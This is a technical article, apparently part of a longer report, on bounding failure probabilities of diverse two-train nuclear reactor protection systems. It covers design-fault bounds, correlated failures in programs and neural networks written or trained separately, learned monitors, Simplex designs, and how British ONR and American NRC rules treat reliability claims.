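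A guard that perfectly implements its check can still cause harm if it checks the wrong property. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled in May 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. The stalled aircraft was in fact rolling that fast. The monitor, working as designed, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays for a while as they tried to recover.

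Similarly, a Y-train's trip limit may be a poor indicator of certain leaks, and q in the combined bound should include this uncertainty.

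## When both trains can contain design faults

Some plants have no simple hardware train. Both trains may run software, or one may use a complex programmable chip. The worst-case bound does not hold for these plants, because neither train has a constant pfd within each demand class.

An assessor can still claim the pfd of the better train for the whole system. Claiming a lower pfd requires evidence about where the trains fail or how far their failures overlap.

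### The smaller pfd in each subdomain

The better train's pfd is a limit for any group of demands as well as for all demands together. If the X-train is better at full power and the Y-train at low power, the assessor can use the X-train's pfd for demands at full power and the Y-train's for demands at low power. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2003), in *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems*, use this reasoning to limit the pfd of a specific pair of programs. They divide the demands into subdomains, which are like demand classes except that neither train needs a constant pfd within them. Then

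system pfd ≤ Σ f(i) × min(pX(i), pY(i)),

where min means the smaller of the two. The bound does not require independence of any kind.

In the following invented example, each train has an average pfd of 0.001.

| Subdomain | Share of demands | Pfd of X-train | Pfd of Y-train | Share × smaller pfd, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full power | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 90 |
| Low power | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.0005 | 45 |
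| Start-up | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0055 | 55 |
| All | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 190 |

Without the subdomains, the assessor could claim only 1,000 in a million. With them, the claim is 190 in a million.

A finer division of the demands can lower the bound further and never raises it. Suppose that half of the demands at full power are slow events and half are fast. The X-train's pfd is 0.00018 for slow events and 0.00002 for fast ones, while the Y-train's is 0.00004 and 0.00196. Each train's average pfd at full power is unchanged, but the smaller pfd is now 0.00004 for slow events and 0.00002 for fast ones, so full power contributes 27 in a million to the bound instead of 90. The bound falls because the Y-train is better for slow events, although it is worse at full power overall. If the X-train were better for both kinds of event, the split would not change the bound.

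In the extreme case, every demand is its own subdomain. A program always does the same thing on a fully specified demand, so the smaller of the two programs' pfds is 1 where both fail and 0 everywhere else. The bound then equals the true system pfd.

But the figures for each subdomain have to come from evidence, and a finer division leaves fewer tests in each. If both trains pass 46,050 tests from the operational profile, each has a pfd below 0.0001 with 99% confidence. An analyst who divides these tests among three subdomains and calculates a separate 99% limit for each gets three contributions of 0.0001, or 0.0003 in total. The division helps only if the evidence shows that different trains are better in different subdomains. Off-the-shelf products with long service records under different conditions might provide such evidence, and Popov, Strigini and colleagues consider their results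 especially useful for systems built from existing products.

Knowing only the average pfd of one train is not enough. In the six-class example, a program with an average pfd of 0.001 could make the X-train fail at least as often as the Y-train in every class. The sum would then be 466 in a million, which is the Y-train's pfd.

### Bounds from the hardest and easiest demands

Bishop and Strigini derive a bound from the highest difficulty of any demand, where difficulty is the proportion of possible programs that fail on that demand. This bound applies even before anyone has written the programs, when there is no record of where they fail. Knowing the lowest difficulty as well makes the bound tighter.

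Let h and l be the highest and lowest difficulty, and P the average pfd of a single program. Every difficulty θ lies between l and h, so (h − θ) × (θ − l) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives θ² ≤ (h + l) × θ − h × l, and averaging over all demands gives

average pfd of a pair ≤ (h + l) × P − h × l.

The two sides are equal if only the hardest and the easiest demands ever occur.

For their set of about 3,000 programs, h is 0.2282 and l is 0.1012. The bound exceeds the independence value by the largest percentage when the average pfd of a single program is about 0.14. The pair's average pfd is then at most 0.0230, about 17% above the 0.0196 that independence would give. Using the highest difficulty alone would give a bound of 0.0319, which is 63% above independence.

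Bishop and Strigini also consider an assessor who knows only the ratio k between the highest and lowest difficulty. For programs with small pfds, the worst case is P² multiplied by (k + 1)² / 4k. This factor is 1.17 for the 3,000 programs, where k is 2.25, but 3.0 for a k of 10 and 25.5 for a k of 100. If there is even one demand on which no program would fail, k is infinite and the ratio gives no useful limit. This severely restricts the method's use for protection software, since any competent team will presumably handle the most ordinary demands correctly.

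One way to estimate k is to compare how much logic the program uses for different demands. Bishop and Strigini found that the number of faults in 96 industrial controller programs was roughly proportional to program size. If the most complicated demand used four times as much logic as the simplest, k would be 4 and the worst case would be 56% above the value for independent failures. They acknowledge that nobody can yet derive credible difficulty values for a specific safety application.

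Like Eckhardt and Lee's result, all these bounds apply to the average over possible pairs, not to any particular pair. An average of 1.17 joint failures per million demands could mean that one pair in 500 fails together on 585 demands per million and the other 499 pairs never fail together.

### Confidence that the trains are not worse than independent

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, start from the two trains as built. Their method came out of discussions about a real protection system that had two software trains and was required to fail on no more than one demand in a million. The engineers claimed a pfd of 1 in 10,000 for one train and 1 in 100 for the other, and multiplied them. They accepted that the failures might not be independent, but thought both figures were cautious enough that the product would still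 be safe.

Littlewood and Povyakalo object that this uses caution about each train to offset optimism about the pair, without measuring either. They ask the assessor for the probability that the trains are "not worse than independent", meaning that the system pfd is no higher than the product of the two trains' pfds. They chose this condition because nobody could reasonably be 90% sure of exact independence, which is a single point in a continuous range of possible overlaps.

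Let d be the assessor's doubt, the probability that the trains are worse than independent. In that case the pair may be no better than its better train, so

system pfd ≤ (1 − d) × PX × PY + d × min(PX, PY).

With the engineers' figures and a doubt of 10%, this is 10.9 in a million, about eleven times the requirement.

Failure-free tests of the pair reduce the doubt, because a pair with a large overlap would probably have failed. In one of the paper's examples, both trains have a pfd of 0.001 and the doubt is 10%, which gives a bound of about 101 in a million. After 2,000 failure-free tests, the bound falls to 20.6 in a million and the doubt falls below 4%.

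Reaching one in a million is harder. If the trains have pfds of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, it takes 43,667 failure-free tests with an initial doubt of 10%, but only 1,055 with a doubt of 1%. The number of tests therefore depends heavily on the initial doubt, for which there is little evidence. The paper's only data come from the Knight–Leveson programs. A statistical test found 23 of 162 pairs, or 14%, to be worse than independent, though it could have missed small overlaps. Littlewood and Povyakalo knew of no published figures from real systems.

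They treat each train's pfd as known and record only whether the pair fails. Recording each train's failures as well can have a strange effect if the pfds are still treated as known. In 2000, Littlewood and colleagues gave an example with 10,000 tests of two trains whose pfds are exactly 0.001 and 0.0005. Before the tests, the assessor considers every system pfd up to 0.0005 equally likely, and so is 95% sure that the system pfd is below 0.000475.

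If the trains then fail 10 times and 5 times but never together, the 95% limit falls to 180 in a million. If neither train fails at all, the limit rises to 485 in a million. For fixed pfds, the more often the trains fail together, the fewer demands involve any failure, so a record with no failures is more likely. An assessor who treats the two pfds as certain must therefore take such a record as evidence that the trains' failures overlap. In practice, the assessor should lower the two pfds instead.

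### Programs written by language models

Two studies from 2026 measured how often programs written by language models fail together. These programs are ordinary code that engineers can read, unlike a neural network that makes decisions during operation.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. The study combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and asked each for one program. The 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests then ran on the same million random inputs.

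Of these programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio of 3.7 is lower than the ratio of about ten for the students' programs, but one very poor program distorts it. That program failed 10,469 times and accounts for about three-quarters of the expected joint failures. Among the Pascal programs alone, 419 inputs caused joint failures, compared with fewer than three expected.

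Results for individual pairs are more relevant to a one-out-of-two system. The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs, and 918 of these include a program that never failed. In the other 210 pairs, both programs had failures. In 121 of those, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so the pair would fail as often as either program alone. Many of these 121 pairs combined programs from different agents or in different languages.

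The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

The counts also suggest a value for the doubt d. In 154 of the 1,128 pairs, or 14%, the programs failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent, which is close to the figure for the students' programs. But if an assessor has already seen both programs fail, the relevant proportion is 154 out of 210, or 73%. For two trains that each have a pfd of 1 in 10,000, the bound before any tests of the pair is 14 in a million with a doubt of 14%, and 73 in a million with a doubt of 73%. The second bound is not much better than the 100 in a million for a single train.

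For *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write programs for 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompt styles. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average was 71.8%. The second figure is probably the better guide for protection software, which has to work in extreme conditions.

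They also measured how much a majority vote would help. Single programs were completely correct 88% of the time and groups of five 91% of the time, which is 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When all five programs came from the same language model, the figure was only 24%. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly at all. These percentages do not apply to a one-out-of-two system, which does not take a majority vote, but using different language models would probably still help.

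### Learned components that make the same errors

If each train contains a neural network, the two networks may err on the same demands. Most recent measurements of shared errors come from language models that answer questions, a very different task from that of a protection system. These measurements can still indicate whether separately trained models tend to make the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are more likely to share errors if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Its main measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A protection train has only one dangerous wrong answer, not shutting the plant down, so two trains that are both wrong always agree, and the relevant quantity is how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language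 Models* (2026) reports how often both models are wrong separately from how often they agree on the wrong answer. The difference in measures may be one reason Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend, with stronger models having more distinctive failures.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two language models accept the same false statement, using 15 models from five families and five sets of statements. Judged by their written answers, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements. The figure was 9.1% when the researchers inferred each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one such method, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

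The covariance formula explains why this share fell so little. For two error rates p1 and p2 with correlation ρ, it becomes

joint error rate = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2)).

The models in the study made many errors, so the product p1 × p2 was a large part of the total, and a lower correlation could not reduce that part. When failures are rare, the second term, which depends on the correlation, makes up almost all of the total. If two trains each have a pfd of 0.001, a correlation of 0.36 gives 361 joint failures per million demands and a correlation of 0.26 gives 261, whereas independence would give 1. Choosing networks from different families would cut joint failures by 28%, but the pair would still be only about four times as reliable as one train. Nobody knows whether correlations between common errors also apply to rare ones.

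### Learned monitors

A second network can also act as a monitor that checks the first and orders a shutdown if it disagrees. The two together fail when the first network misses a demand and the monitor misses it too:

joint pfd = pfd of the first network × share of its misses that the monitor also misses.

The monitor's success rate over all demands is a poor guide to this share, because the first network's misses may be unusually hard demands. Suppose the first network has a pfd of 0.001, and engineers want to show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of its misses. They need 29 misses, and the monitor has to catch every one. Collecting 29 misses takes about 29,000 simulated demands, and the engineers cannot use those misses to train the monitor. About 30,000 failure-free tests of the two networks together would directly show a joint pfd below 1 in 10,000, so testing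 the monitor separately saves almost no testing.

A monitor may also be least reliable when conditions are unfamiliar. Gorbett and colleagues trained detectors to find shared errors among the statements that both models accepted. On familiar kinds of statement, their best detector ranked a shared error as more suspicious than a correct agreement 82% of the time. On new sets of statements, performance fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

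They also propose a check that works without knowing the right answers. A model that accepts both a statement and its opposite must be wrong about one of them, so if two models both do this, they share an error. In a plant, engineers could ask each network separately whether the pressure is above its limit and whether it is below. However, a network that gets both answers wrong is consistent, so it passes the check. In the experiments, these consistent errors made up 22% to 70% of the shared errors in written answers, and up to 95% when judgements were inferred from internal activity.

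Bloomfield and Rushby accept learned monitors as a first layer of protection if simpler systems guard them in turn and the last guard is conventionally engineered.

### Different models or different inputs

Engineers can give two networks different designs, different inputs, or both. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, study each approach in a driving simulator, either running different networks on the same camera image or using images from several cameras on the same vehicle.

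For each combination they calculate "coverage", the share of objects that at least one version handles correctly, and "certainty", the share that all versions handle correctly. They argue that the reliability of the combined system lies between these two figures, whatever rule the system uses to combine the outputs. In their example, two detectors process a picture of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog, so coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

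A one-out-of-two system needs only one detection, so for missed objects it reaches the upper limit. One minus the coverage then resembles a system pfd, but it is not one because it is based on objects instead of demands and includes false detections, which would cause needless shutdowns in a protection system.

Two networks that read the same sensor both receive its noise, and two copies of one network have the same gaps in their training even if they read different sensors. Using different networks and different sensors helps with both problems. But real demands are rare, so both networks probably have to learn from simulated ones. If the simulation models slow leaks incorrectly, both networks may learn the wrong response.

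### A learned layer with a verified safety layer

Designers can avoid relying on two learned components by keeping one side simple. In a Simplex design, a capable component that nobody can fully verify runs the system, and a simple, verified one overrides it when necessary. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to vehicles. A neural network drives, while a safety layer looks for obstacles with a conventional algorithm and a laser scanner (LiDAR). An earlier proof guarantees that this algorithm detects any obstacle taller than a threshold that increases with distance. From this guarantee, the designers calculate a maximum speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time.

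For obstacles in the vehicle's path, this works as a one-out-of-two system, because the vehicle can avoid a collision if either layer detects the obstacle. However, the safety layer also reacts to obstacles in the next lane, which causes needless braking. Bansal and colleagues therefore let the safety layer use the neural network's lane detection, so that it releases the throttle instead of braking for obstacles outside the vehicle's own lane.

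In simulations, the network was made to miss a stationary obstacle. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the vehicle completed its route in one of ten runs with the earlier design and in seven of ten with the new one. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the vehicle collided in all ten runs with the network alone and in none with either design that had a safety layer. Ten runs without a collision show only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a collision in a run is below 26%, so the case for safety depends on the proof.

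The proof assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. The new design also relies on correct lane detection. Bansal and colleagues argue that this reliance does not weaken the guarantee, because a vehicle that misjudges its lane is unsafe anyway. They call a function independent if it neither supplies information to the network's obstacle detection nor receives information from it, and they allow the safety layer to use only independent functions.

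This is independence in the flow of information, and it does not make errors statistically independent. In the test vehicle, a single network produces both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same sensors, so glare could cause both to fail at once. Let a be the probability that a lane error by itself makes the vehicle act unsafely, b the same probability for a missed obstacle, and c the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the paper's formula gives a failure probability of a in the earlier design and

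a + b × c × (1 − a)

in the new one. If a is 0.2, b is 0.9 and c is 0.5, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.56. Without any safety layer it would be 0.92.

A comparable plant design would be a hard-wired trip that a neural network could block when it classified an alarming reading as harmless. This might prevent some needless shutdowns, but the Y-train would contain a learned component, so the worst-case bound would no longer apply.

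## What regulators and standards accept

An operator can rely on a calculated upper bound, such as 7.32 failures per million demands for a pair of trains, only if the regulator accepts it. Standards and regulators set conditions on how engineers develop a system. Some also set a lowest pfd that anyone may claim, whatever the calculation gives.

### Safety integrity levels

The standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For functions that act no more than once a year, each level has a range of average probabilities of failure on demand (pfds).

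| Safety integrity level | Average pfd |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

Each band includes its lower limit, so a pfd of exactly 0.0001 is in SIL 3. For functions that act more often, the bands use dangerous failures per hour instead.

The pfd in this table is the standard's PFDavg, which leaves out most software failures. For design faults, the standard instead prescribes methods for specification, design and testing. Each device gets a rating for the quality of its design, and a function's level can be no higher than the lowest rating among its devices. If a train's hardware has a pfd of 0.0002 but its program is rated only SIL 2, the function is SIL 2.

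A SIL 3 rating for a program therefore records how its developers worked. It does not show that the program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, so an analyst who wants to use 0.001 in the worst-case bound needs other evidence for that figure.

### Claims for computer-based systems in Britain

According to *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?*, British nuclear operators write a safety case for each plant under a system that regulators designed to be non-prescriptive. The operator chooses the argument, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge it. For a computer-based system, ONR tells its inspectors to start from a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 0.3 and to accept a lower one only with a robust justification.

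The lowest probability of failure that can be claimed for a system depends on its class. Class 1 systems are the principal means of carrying out the most important safety functions.

| Class | Development methods ONR expects | Pfd normally acceptable at first | Lowest pfd with sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

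For class 1, ONR is stricter than the standard. A pfd of 0.0001 falls in the SIL 3 band, but ONR expects SIL 4 methods for it. ONR considers 0.0001 the lowest pfd anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques, though it might accept a lower one if software engineering advances.

The justification has two parts. The first, "production excellence", covers the developers' work, including their standards, quality management and tests. If this work has weaknesses, the operator must compensate with measures that target them. In the second part, a team independent of the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods. If this team finds many faults, the operator must not only have them corrected but also re-examine the whole production process for similar errors and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

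ONR highly recommends statistical testing but wants the case for software to rest mainly on "deterministic" evidence, such as analysis of the code and compliance with standards. A good test result cannot make up for a poor development process.

The same tests can also support two different pfd figures, depending on the confidence level. ONR expects 95% to 99% confidence when inspectors assess the system itself. The plant's probabilistic safety analysis, which adds up the risks from all accident sequences, normally uses best estimates, at 50% confidence. 46,050 failure-free tests support a pfd of 0.0001 at 99% confidence and 0.000015 at 50%. In the six-class example, these software pfds give worst-case bounds of 1.02 and 0.34 in a million, so an operator who quotes a bound has to state the confidence level of the software pfd used to calculate it.

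### When the limit decides

The limit of 0.0001 applies to a whole computer-based system, including its hardware. It does not affect the X-train in the six-class example, because that train's hardware alone fails on 0.000136 of demands, which is already above the limit. A second limit matters more for the pair of trains.

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) limit claims for common-cause failure wherever a system depends on redundant or diverse parts for high reliability. In general, the claim should be no better than one failure in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods could support for a simple system. A complex or novel system may need a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. In exceptional circumstances, an operator with very good data can argue for a better figure.

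Suppose an inspector treats the two trains as diverse parts of one protection system. With a software pfd of 0.001, the worst-case bound on the system's pfd is 7.32 in a million, but the operator can claim no better than the limit of 10 in a million. For a fault that occurs once in ten years, this raises the claimed accident frequency from 0.73 to 1 in a million years.

The next table applies two of ONR's limits to the same example. All figures after the first column are failures per million demands.

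| Software's average pfd | Worst-case bound | Claim with a limit of 1 in 100,000 | Claim with a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| 0.1 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 0.01 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 7.32 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1.02 | 10 | 100 |

If the lowest permitted claim is 1 in 100,000, a software pfd of about 0.0014 is enough to reach it. Better software would still make the plant safer, but the operator could not claim a lower pfd for the system. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would make no sense for this pair, because the operator could already claim a lower figure, 466 in a million, for the Y-train alone.

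An inspector might instead treat the trains as two independent safety measures, as ONR recommends when common-cause failure prevents one system from reaching the required reliability. The common-cause limit would then apply to each train separately, and the operator could claim a failure probability of 7.32 in a million. Sizewell B, which has a simple hardware-based secondary system, is a precedent. ONR reports that the requirement for its two systems together was 1 in 10 million, which is the product of their separate requirements and a hundred times lower than the common-cause limit.

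If ONR accepts multiplication for such a pair, using the worst-case bound is more cautious. In the six-class example, the bound is about 14 times higher than the product.

The bound leaves out demands that nobody foresaw, which is still a good argument for a limit on the pair. Littlewood and Rushby add their term C to the calculated figure, whereas ONR's limit replaces the calculated figure only when that figure is lower.

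The limit may change. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, gives no figure in its principle on common-cause failure. ONR writes that claims of high reliability are credible only with measures such as diversity and segregation. The guide that sets the separate limit of 0.0001 for computer-based systems is due for its next major review in December 2026.

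### American rules on common-cause failure

In the United States, the usual analysis starts from the consequences of a software failure instead of its probability. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) is the regulator's guidance to its staff on reviewing digital systems in which one design fault could disable several redundant parts. NRC considers that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such a failure is, but that engineers can still work out how it would affect the plant.

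The applicant takes each event in the plant's safety analysis, such as a loss of grid power, and assumes that the common-cause failure happens at the same time. With "best-estimate" methods, the applicant uses realistic starting values for power, temperature and pressure, counts on equipment that the failure does not affect, and does not have to assume a second, unrelated event. If the consequences are acceptable, the plant needs no further protection against that failure.

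If they are not, the applicant can rely on a diverse means that is unlikely to have the same fault. This can be an existing system, a new one, or action by the operators if they have enough time. It can perform a different function from the one that failed, and it need not be safety-grade if its quality is good enough. The control room also needs displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system, unless the applicant shows that another arrangement is equally safe.

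In the six-class example, assuming that the software fails on every demand would leave only the Y-train to provide protection. Statistical testing does little to justify relaxing this assumption. To rule out a common-cause failure through testing, NRC's criteria require testing every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. Passing 46,050 random demands would not meet these criteria. An applicant can also rule out the failure by showing enough diversity within the digital system, or propose another method with a technical basis for it.

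Since 2023, NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* has allowed an alternative, "risk-informed" approach that does use probabilities. The applicant may show that a common-cause failure is not significant for the plant's overall risk, in which case a diverse automatic system may be unnecessary. If the plant has a suitable hardware-only train, the worst-case bound could supply a figure for this argument, but NRC would have to accept the software pfd used to calculate it.

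The branch position is guidance for staff, and applicants can propose other ways to comply with the regulations. One of those regulations, General Design Criterion 22, requires designers to use techniques such as functional diversity "to the extent practical" to prevent loss of the protection function. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that NRC has proposed a 553-page revision of the wider licensing rules.

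### Numbers or required diversity

The British method needs a number because the operator has to compare the frequency of an accident with a target. An assessor who knows only that the plant can survive a software failure during a particular event cannot work out how often both trains will fail. A number can also reflect the strength of the evidence. A program that has passed 50,000 tests deserves more trust than one that has passed 500, but a requirement for diversity alone does not distinguish between them. It is also easier to disprove a numerical claim by testing than a claim that the developers followed good practice.

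The objection is that the number may be more precise than the evidence supports. ONR itself points out that IEC 61513, the nuclear industry's standard for these systems, calls software reliability "usually a qualitative measure". ONR's limits are round figures based on judgement. Under the American method, a mistaken estimate of the software's pfd cannot hide a weakness in the plant, because the analyst assumes the software fails and then looks for equipment that would cope with the failure.

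But diversity is also hard to measure. The NRC mentions a method for scoring a system's diversity, but warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that applicants should not rely on it alone. Even a hard-wired train can have the same wrong trip limit as a computer-based one. The American method therefore replaces the difficult judgement of how often the software fails with the difficult judgement of whether the backup could share the software's fault.

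Neither regulator relies entirely on one approach. ONR wants deterministic evidence before it accepts a reliability figure, while NRC now accepts risk-informed arguments. ONR is stricter about the choice of equipment. When the most important functions need diverse safety systems and one of those systems uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without a computer. NRC does not require even the diverse manual controls to be hard-wired.

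ONR considers it an open question whether anyone can show that two software trains are independent enough to multiply their pfds. It may still accept such a design as a special case, with an independent assessment of everything that could make both trains fail.

These arguments support using the worst-case bound to supplement required diversity. Diversity provides the hardware-only train, and the bound gives the reliability the operator can claim for the pair without assuming the two trains fail independently.

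### Machine learning in late 2026

In September 2024, the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The 27-page paper covers topics including the consequences of an AI failure and the degree of autonomy, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*. An outline in a World Institute for Nuclear Security briefing (WINS, 2024) also lists the use of existing principles for engineering safe and secure systems.

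CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) state that their paper represents neither requirements nor guidance. Any future rules on AI will go through each agency's normal process. The paper therefore does not authorise a learned component in a reactor protection function or set conditions under which a regulator would have to accept one.

Work since then has also covered AI outside protection systems. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an international project under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency that examined AI for real-time monitoring of nuclear plants, using a mock case for safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency has published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* in a series that presents good practices and practical examples.

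ONR's draft principles for 2026 discuss AI as a tool for writing safety cases. The operator should check that the generated material is suitable and tell readers if AI had a substantial influence on the content or analysis. The draft principle on programmable safety systems covers any system that relies on software or programmable logic and sets no separate conditions for learned components.

An operator who wanted a neural network in the X-train would therefore probably have to justify it under the general rules for software. In Britain, the starting point would be a pfd of about 0.3. In the six-class example, that pfd gives a worst-case bound of 186 in a million, which is still 2.5 times better than the Y-train alone.

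A lower claim would need both parts of ONR's justification, and some of the expected evidence is poorly suited to neural networks. For class 1 systems, ONR expects a rigorous analysis of the source code. Many networks carry out the same sequence of arithmetic for every input, and the numbers learned in training determine the answer. Inspecting the code can show that the arithmetic is right, but not which demands the network will fail on. Statistical testing is easier to apply to neural networks, as long as engineers freeze the network before testing it.

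The network's novelty could also lead an inspector to set a stricter common-cause limit. If the limit for the pair were 1 in 10,000, a network with an average pfd of about 0.088 would be enough to reach it, and a more reliable network would not lower the pfd that could be claimed for the pair.

Under the American rules, an applicant could not feasibly test every possible input to a network that reads several sensors. The applicant could instead assume that the network fails and show that the hard-wired train or the operators would cope. That argument does not require a pfd for the network. The applicant would still have to analyse what happens if a design fault makes the network act when there is no demand, because NRC requires that analysis for digital systems.
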